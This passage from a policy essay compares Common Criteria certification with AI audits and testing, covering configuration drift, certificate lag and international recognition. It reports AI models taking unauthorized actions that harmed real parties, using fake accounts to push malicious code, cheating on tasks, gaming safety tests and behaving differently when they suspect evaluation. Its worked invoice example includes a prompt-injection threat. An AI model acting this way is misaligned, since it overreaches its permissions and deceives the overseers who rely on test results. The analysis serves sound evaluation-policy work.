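The AALs have a similar name to the evaluation assurance levels (EALs) but measure different things. An EAL evaluation covers one product, and the evaluators assume that the vendor's documents describe it honestly unless they find a discrepancy. The AALs cover the whole company, and the upper levels differ from the lower ones mainly in how they treat the possibility that the company is lying. AAL-3 also requires someone other than the audited company to pay for the audit.

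The AALs have no equivalent of attack potential, so an AAL-2 audit has no fixed pass mark, and two companies audited at the same level could pose very different dangers. Brundage and colleagues intend this, because an auditor can also be confident that a company's safeguards are poor. But a company could advertise "AAL-2" the way Secure Computing advertised "EAL4+", and a hurried buyer would probably mistake it for a safety rating.

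The proposal is stricter than the Common Criteria about findings that go out of date. A developer can change the risk from a system by giving it a new tool, relaxing a filter or sending some users' questions to a different model. Brundage and colleagues call this *configuration drift* and warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds and to lapse automatically when any of them is no longer met. From AAL-2 upwards, auditors would also check that the model they tested is the one customers get. Under the Common Criteria, customers must check this themselves by comparing version numbers.

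The report also proposes the missing institutions, an accreditation programme for auditors and an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation. Its model is the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. Many of the contributors work for organizations that would do the audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they would benefit from demand for deeper audits, but they also know better than most people what access an auditor needs.

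No evaluator at Anthropic or OpenAI has announced an AAL for its work. Transluce's pilot looks like AAL-1 based on its length, though its access to internal safety documents goes somewhat beyond that level. METR's position at Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2.

### Promises between governments and companies

Companies and governments have recently made several commitments to outside testing. Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its own programme fulfils its commitments under the accord.

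On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, the signers promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

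Neither the Common Criteria arrangement nor the Paris Call is legally binding, but Common Criteria members made a specific promise to recognize one another's certificates up to a stated level. A signer of the Paris Call can decide when testing is appropriate, who should do it and what to do with the result. China is outside both. The United States is also outside the Paris Call, but it helped found the Common Criteria and still runs one of its main schemes.

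Two weeks later, on 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* reported. The framework would include China, the United States and nearly 200 other countries. By comparison, the 13 countries that signed the Common Criteria arrangement of 2000 had spent most of the 1990s agreeing on how to test a firewall or an operating system.

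## Which limits of the Common Criteria AI testing is likely to share

Few published works compare the Common Criteria with AI testing. The closest comparison is in a list of problems the standard has not solved, at the end of Patel's survey of failed evaluations. A protection profile works because its writers can list what a product must do, such as which encryption methods it offers, and a laboratory can check each entry. Patel points out that nobody can write such a list for an AI component. Its behavior comes from training, its version changes whenever the developer adjusts its weights (the numbers that training produces), and people discover its typical failures only by using or attacking it. Patel concludes that it is still unclear what a security requirement for an AI classifier should specify, or how a laboratory would test it.

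Patel also notes that people made the same complaints about the Orange Book that they now make about the Common Criteria: evaluations were too slow for product cycles, vendors bore most of the cost, and users did not run the certified configuration. Patel suspects that these problems come from certification itself, not from any one standard. If so, an AI testing scheme would have them too, even if it were not based on the Common Criteria.

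Others have compared AI testing with cybersecurity testing more broadly. In *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*, published by Microsoft, Baker calls sixty years of security standards and tests "at best a partial success". He thinks the politics behind their failures may also show how AI standards will succeed and fail. In the 2025 podcast episode *AI Testing and Evaluation*, Britain's former cybersecurity chief Ciaran Martin discussed differentiated standards and partnerships between government and industry. *Towards Adaptive AI Governance* (2025) calls for "common criteria" for AI and for mutual recognition agreements, but uses the phrase in its ordinary sense.

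None of these sources contains predictions that later events could contradict. The six predictions below, the worked example and the judgments about policy are all inferences from the Common Criteria's record.

### Results will hold for one configuration

A test result for an AI agent will apply only to the model version, system prompt (the standing instructions a company gives the model), tools and safeguards that the testers used. Changing any of these can change what the agent is able or inclined to do, and there are too many combinations to test.

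Take an invented agent that handles supplier invoices. A claim in the style of a security target might begin like this:

- Target of evaluation: version 4.1 of a model, system prompt 12, a filter that screens incoming text for hidden instructions, and tools that read the invoice mailbox, look up suppliers and draft payments.
- Environment: the bank's software sends no payment until an employee approves it, and employees are honest.
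- Threat: an attacker hides instructions to the agent in an invoice.

The company later either gives the agent a tool for e-mailing suppliers about missing invoices or edits one line of the prompt so that the agent asks an employee only about discrepancies above €500.

| Claim | Basis | With the e-mail tool | With the edited prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent cannot send money without an employee's approval | The bank's software | Holds, unless the bank takes orders by e-mail | Holds |
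| Company data cannot leave without an employee's approval | Payments are the only way out | Lapses | Holds |
| The log records every use of a tool | Software around the tools | Holds if the software also covers the new tool | Holds |
| Hidden instructions change the account number in fewer than 0.5% of attacks | No failures in 1,000 test invoices | Lapses until someone retests it | Lapses until someone retests it |

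The last claim is statistical. If the true failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 independent tests would be (1 − p)^1000. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.3%, so the laboratory can be fairly confident that the rate is below 0.5%. This applies only to attacks like the ones it tried. With the e-mail tool, an attacker can reply to the agent and try again, which the 1,000 single invoices did not test.

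Claims that depend on ordinary software outside the model mostly still hold after both changes. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, likewise has reviewers check that a safeguard works independently of the model's judgment and that the model cannot bypass it.

There is some evidence that one line can matter this much. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task that tempted it to cheat. The model took a shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when one added sentence said that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same sentence reduced the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls these results very tentative, but they suggest that a laboratory could not assume a prompt would have the same effect even on the next version of the same model.

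Testers also choose configurations that customers don't get. In mid-2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the testers had enabled internet access and switched off the cybersecurity safeguards that come with generally released models such as Fable 5. The rate of 9 in 43 therefore doesn't estimate how often ordinary customers would see such behavior.

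This prediction could be too pessimistic, because testing with safeguards switched off has an advantage. A model that fails at a dangerous task with every useful tool and no safeguards will presumably also fail with fewer tools and more safeguards, so one permissive test could cover many products. This reasoning supports claims about what a model cannot do, at least until someone builds a better tool, but not claims about how an agent will choose to behave. The prediction would be wrong if retests in customers' own configurations, with prompts and tools the laboratory had never seen, usually agreed with the certificate.

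### Certificates will trail releases

Certification requires a test, a report and a review, and the developer keeps improving the model in the meantime. The incident with Mythos 5 happened in July 2026, and Anthropic and AISI published their detailed investigations of the model's behavior on 23 October. By 12 November, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) was already comparing Mythos 5.2 with Mythos 5.1. A certification body would have added another round of review.

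Testing can also stop. After the incident, AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests to tighten internet access, add live monitoring and redesign the evaluations. It resumed most of its work around 1 October, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). If certificates had depended on those tests, no developer could have obtained one during the pause.

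For software that changes every week, Patel considers two alternatives. A scheme could certify the process that produces new versions and spot-check some of them, or certify a small, stable core and let the rest change. Patel warns that both would give up part of what a certificate now means, and that no scheme has a workable version of either.

Governments could avoid much of the delay by testing models before release, as some already do. On 5 May 2026, CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, announced agreements for such tests with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (carvao, 2026, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*). If developers had to wait for the result, they could release a model and its certificate on the same day. The prediction would be wrong if most leading models had a certificate for the exact version on sale and those certificates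 stayed current as developers updated the models.

### Documented process will be easier to certify than behavior

A certifier who has to sign something by a deadline will find it easier to approve a company's procedure for vetting new models than the models' behavior. The certifier can finish checking whether the company has such a procedure and follows it, but can't finish checking how a model behaves, because users can always ask it something new.

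Existing certificates and rules fit this pattern. Companies can already get certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for managing AI work, while the European standards for testing high-risk systems missed their 2025 target. *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes using a catalogue from Fraunhofer, a German research organization, to assess emotion recognition software. It concludes that neither this assessment nor an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate establishes compliance with the EU's AI Act.

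*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that 90 of 136 provisions provide for self-assessment. Thirty accept assessment by an independent third party, and some allow either. Only two of the twenty jurisdictions mention tests of whether people can stop or override a system.

*R-BED* grades each safeguard on four levels, which can help show what a certificate leaves out. At the first level, the safeguard exists and someone has recorded it. At the second, a reviewer has approved the design. The third requires measurements that meet a threshold set in advance, and the fourth requires an independent party to verify those measurements. An auditor could confirm the first two levels for the invoice agent's filter by reading documents, but would need the 1,000 test invoices to confirm the third. If this prediction is right, most AI certificates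 will cover only the first two levels, and buyers will assume that they cover all four.

On the other hand, a model's behavior is unusually easy to sample. A laboratory can put thousands of questions to a model overnight, and the government institutes have concentrated on such tests rather than on audits of paperwork. They may find it natural to build a scheme around them. The prediction would be wrong if a recognized scheme set pass marks for behavior and issued more certificates on that basis than auditors issue for management systems.

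### Recognition will settle at a shallow depth

The Common Criteria members lowered their general limit to EAL2 because deeper evaluations depended more on the evaluators' judgment. In AI testing, depth depends largely on the tester's access. A shallow test examines the answers of a publicly available model, while a deeper one may involve switching off safeguards, studying the model's internal activity or reading the company's training records. A foreign government can repeat the shallow test itself, but it has to trust whoever carried out the deeper one.

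Governments do not yet agree on what counts as a pass. The study of twenty jurisdictions found that they name similar kinds of tests but differ on thresholds. For example, two countries could both require simulated attacks on an agent but disagree about whether a 2% failure rate is acceptable.

Their agreements with one another are correspondingly modest. AISI describes a May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart as a plan to collaborate on best practices and share research findings, and a June statement with Germany also concerns collaboration. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Looking ahead* (2025) went further, suggesting that the EU's AI Office and AISI align their methods so they could recognize each other's risk measurements. Under its proposals, they would still keep some sensitive risks and incidents to themselves.

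If international recognition covers only shallow tests, it will save little, because those tests are the easiest to repeat. Deeper tests take up the most staff time at the company and carry the greatest risk of leaks.

The best reason to expect more is that only a few governments can test the most capable models, and some of them have already tested together. They could form a small group that inspects its members closely, as the European SOG-IS countries did for smart cards. The prediction would be wrong if two governments accepted each other's verdicts from tests with safeguards off or with access to model internals, without repeating the tests.

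### The most sensitive tests will stay national

A detailed test of whether a model can help someone attack a power grid could serve as instructions for an attacker. It would also show rival governments what the testers know. Under the Common Criteria arrangement, a member can refuse foreign certificates for products that protect classified information, and governments will probably want a similar exception for AI tests that involve hacking or weapons.

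The United States has moved in this direction with Executive Order 14409. Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* objects that the criteria and results of the order's AI benchmarks will be exempt from freedom of information requests. Smaller companies and academics will not know the threshold or how consistently the government applies it. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) lists a project to add independent assessment and published criteria to the order's approach.

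*The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, makes a related point about proposals to copy FINRA, the industry-funded body that supervises American brokers. Examining a frontier model might produce information that is itself a national security asset, which no FINRA examination has ever done.

Governments could still recognize each other's test results despite secrecy. Common Criteria laboratories already keep their detailed reports confidential, and allied governments share secrets about weapons. Governments also have a stronger reason to cooperate on AI than on firewalls, since a model that helps attackers in one country can help them everywhere. But a government that learns only that a model passed has to trust the tester completely. It would count against the prediction if the United States accepted another country's verdict on a frontier model's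 hacking or biological capabilities, or published thresholds that other countries could apply.

### Agreed tests will be slow to change

Changing a shared test requires the consent of parties with different interests. Developers that have prepared for the old version want to keep it, and countries that have issued certificates under it may not want a new test to cast doubt on those certificates. Changing the test also makes new results harder to compare with old ones. The longest gap between versions of the network device profile was 40 months.

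Models change much faster. peralice published a post arguing that models often keep cheating when it is obvious that they are in a test. Four days later, a new model was behaving differently. *Repurposing the Wheel* (Narayanan, Seymour and colleagues, 2023) had already warned that standards for AI are hard to set because AI lacks universal definitions and has an enormous number of possible uses.

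AISI redesigned its riskiest tests in about two months after the incident, but it didn't have to ask 35 other governments. An international group might match that speed if it kept the tests separate from the agreement, so that experts could update them without a unanimous vote. The network device community already issues small corrections in weeks. One successful replacement would be good evidence against the prediction, for example if members discovered that developers had trained their models on a shared test, replaced it in every country within three months, and rechecked the certificates that relied on it.

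### Models that suspect a test

A firewall works the same way in a laboratory as in an office unless someone programs it to behave differently, and an evaluator who read the source code might find those instructions. An AI model can pick up signs of a test without being programmed to look for them. Researchers call this *evaluation awareness*, and no ordinary IT product has a close counterpart.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems were weakening. In one AISI test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of cases, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The figure doesn't show how often the model concluded that it was being tested or acted on that possibility. It still undermines a certificate based on test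 behavior, because such a certificate is reliable only if the model behaves the same way when it sees no sign of a test.

The invoice calculation shows how much can depend on that assumption. A laboratory that sees no failures in 1,000 tests can put the failure rate below about 0.3%. Suppose the model wrote that it might be in a test in 960 of them, and a cautious reviewer set those aside. With no failures in the remaining 40, the same formula gives a limit of about 7%, more than twenty times as high. The reviewer might be discarding good evidence, but the remaining 40 could also be misleading, since a model may recognize a test without writing this down. The laboratory cannot tell from the pass rate which limit is closer to the true failure rate.

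Awareness of being tested matters if it changes behavior, and the evidence on that is mixed. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during its own audits. As cheema reads the results, in 43% of transcripts the model treated the situation as a test and this shaped a substantive choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much.

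In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (2026), OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen compared how agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. Unexpectedly, all six models did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it either the test's correct objective or an incorrect one shifted the results substantially, in opposite directions. This may help explain why peralice's extra sentence, which mentioned the benchmark and what it measured, had such an effect on Fable 5.2. The two studies used different models and tasks, so this is only a guess.

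Experts with the same evidence can disagree about why a model did well on a test. After the Mythos 5 incident, Anthropic and AISI both found that newer models behaved better, but they disagreed about whether the cause was improved training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). This matters to a buyer because improved training should also help in real use, while awareness would help only as long as the model suspected a test.

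Bad results are easier to interpret than clean ones. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) recreated the incident in simulations. Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The paper therefore recommends treating bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. A certification body could refuse a certificate on such evidence with more confidence than it could grant one after a clean result.

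The problem affects more than one company's models. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few months. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation of its own assessment that awareness may be more common than the company believes. An honest certificate would at least report how often the model showed signs of awareness, give the results with and without those runs, and depend on later checks of how the model behaves in use.

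### Where AI testing has the advantage

Such checks are easier for AI than for most certified products, because many customers use models that run on the developer's computers. The developer can watch for misbehavior and correct a model for everyone at once, whereas owners of older YubiKeys could not update them after researchers found a flaw. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes a combination of fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, simulated deployment and adversarial audits. A certification body could require regular monitoring reports and suspend the certificate if real use stopped matching the tests. This would not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot monitor or recall the copies.

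A scheme for the most capable models would also cover few developers. The Common Criteria register has about 2,000 certificates in force, while CAISI's agreements of May 2026 involved three companies. Government testers could get to know each developer well, but a commercial evaluator with so few possible customers could lose much of its business by offending one. The Council on Foreign Relations compares evaluators funded by AI companies to credit rating agencies paid by bond issuers, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis.

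Automated tests can be repeated cheaply, at least in principle. After a change to the invoice agent's prompt, a laboratory could rerun the same 1,000 invoices within hours. No Common Criteria laboratory can recheck a 50-page configuration guide that quickly. In June 2026, AISI announced that it was making parts of its testing software public, which should help others run automated tests. The savings are smaller for long tasks. peralice found even a simple comparison of cheating rates expensive, and had to choose a single prompt change to test. Frequent retesting with the same questions also gives developers more chances to tune a model to them.

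### Smart cards as a model

Smart card certification is the best precedent for in-depth tests that several governments accept, because it covers a narrow class of products and a standing group of specialists keeps its attack ratings up to date.

Protection against biological misuse looks like a promising first domain for AI testing. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to judge whether such safeguards work or to compare them between models. It makes seven recommendations and outlines a common standard. The approach also fits what Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about Europe's experience. Researchers start with historical data on a particular threat, such as biological weapons, then measure how much AI adds to an attacker's capabilities (*Inside Europe's lessons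 on AI safety as U.S. rules loom*, 2026).

A standing group could decide which attacks every laboratory must try against the safeguards, and how much skill and time each one takes. It could add new attacks as they appear, without revising the whole standard. Part of the list would have to stay secret, both because criminals might use it and because a developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to refuse them and little else. Evaluators would therefore need to invent variations, as smart card evaluators already have to do.

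Smart cards are small and resemble one another, while a general-purpose model can do thousands of unrelated things, and a good result on biology is not evidence about fraud. SOG-IS set up only two technical domains in more than a decade, and its expert group did not prevent ROCA or EUCLEAK, two flaws that went unnoticed in certified chips for years. Patel observes that no evaluation procedure contains a step for finding an unknown flaw. An attack list sets a minimum and makes laboratories easier to compare. Those benefits are probably enough to justify a list for biology and perhaps for hacking, but they would not justify a general certificate of safety.

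### Recognize early or wait

Supporters of early recognition want to avoid the duplication that led governments to create the Common Criteria. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that developers will not want to provide access in many ways, hand over the same information repeatedly or wait through several rounds of tests that produce the same evidence. Conflicting requirements would be worse than duplicate ones. If each country writes its own thresholds into law first, governments will find them much harder to reconcile.

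*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) proposes building on IAF and ILAC, the existing international networks of accreditation bodies. Under its plan, a developer would get one certificate for its management and another for its product, both based on the same standard, and would find it easier to sell abroad. In *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director at the White House, credits cybersecurity's progress to adaptable standards written under uncertainty and warns that waiting will lock in flawed AI systems.

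The case for waiting is that governments would be recognizing results that nobody can yet reproduce. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) says that simulated attacks and benchmarks follow no standard method, so the evidence they produce is hard to verify. The international network of AI institutes is still publishing guidance on basic questions, such as how to make two evaluations comparable. Singapore's institute has published separately on how to test whole AI systems instead of models alone, according to AISI, the British institute. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute wants to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, and is not seeking to mandate requirements.

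Duplication comes mainly from repeated access and test runs, and governments could reduce it now by accepting one another's evidence. One institute would run the tests and share the logs, settings and scores, and each government would reach its own verdict. Accepting a foreign verdict is a much bigger step. It should wait until institutes that test the same model without seeing each other's results usually reach the same conclusion about a specific claim.

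The Common Criteria also shows why it is risky to promise too much at the start. Its members took five years, from 2012 to 2017, to finish moving to a lower recognition limit. If an AI agreement set its first limit too high, lowering it might also take five years, and members would be accepting unreliable verdicts about new models during that time. Starting with a low limit would let members raise it for one kind of test at a time as the evidence improved.
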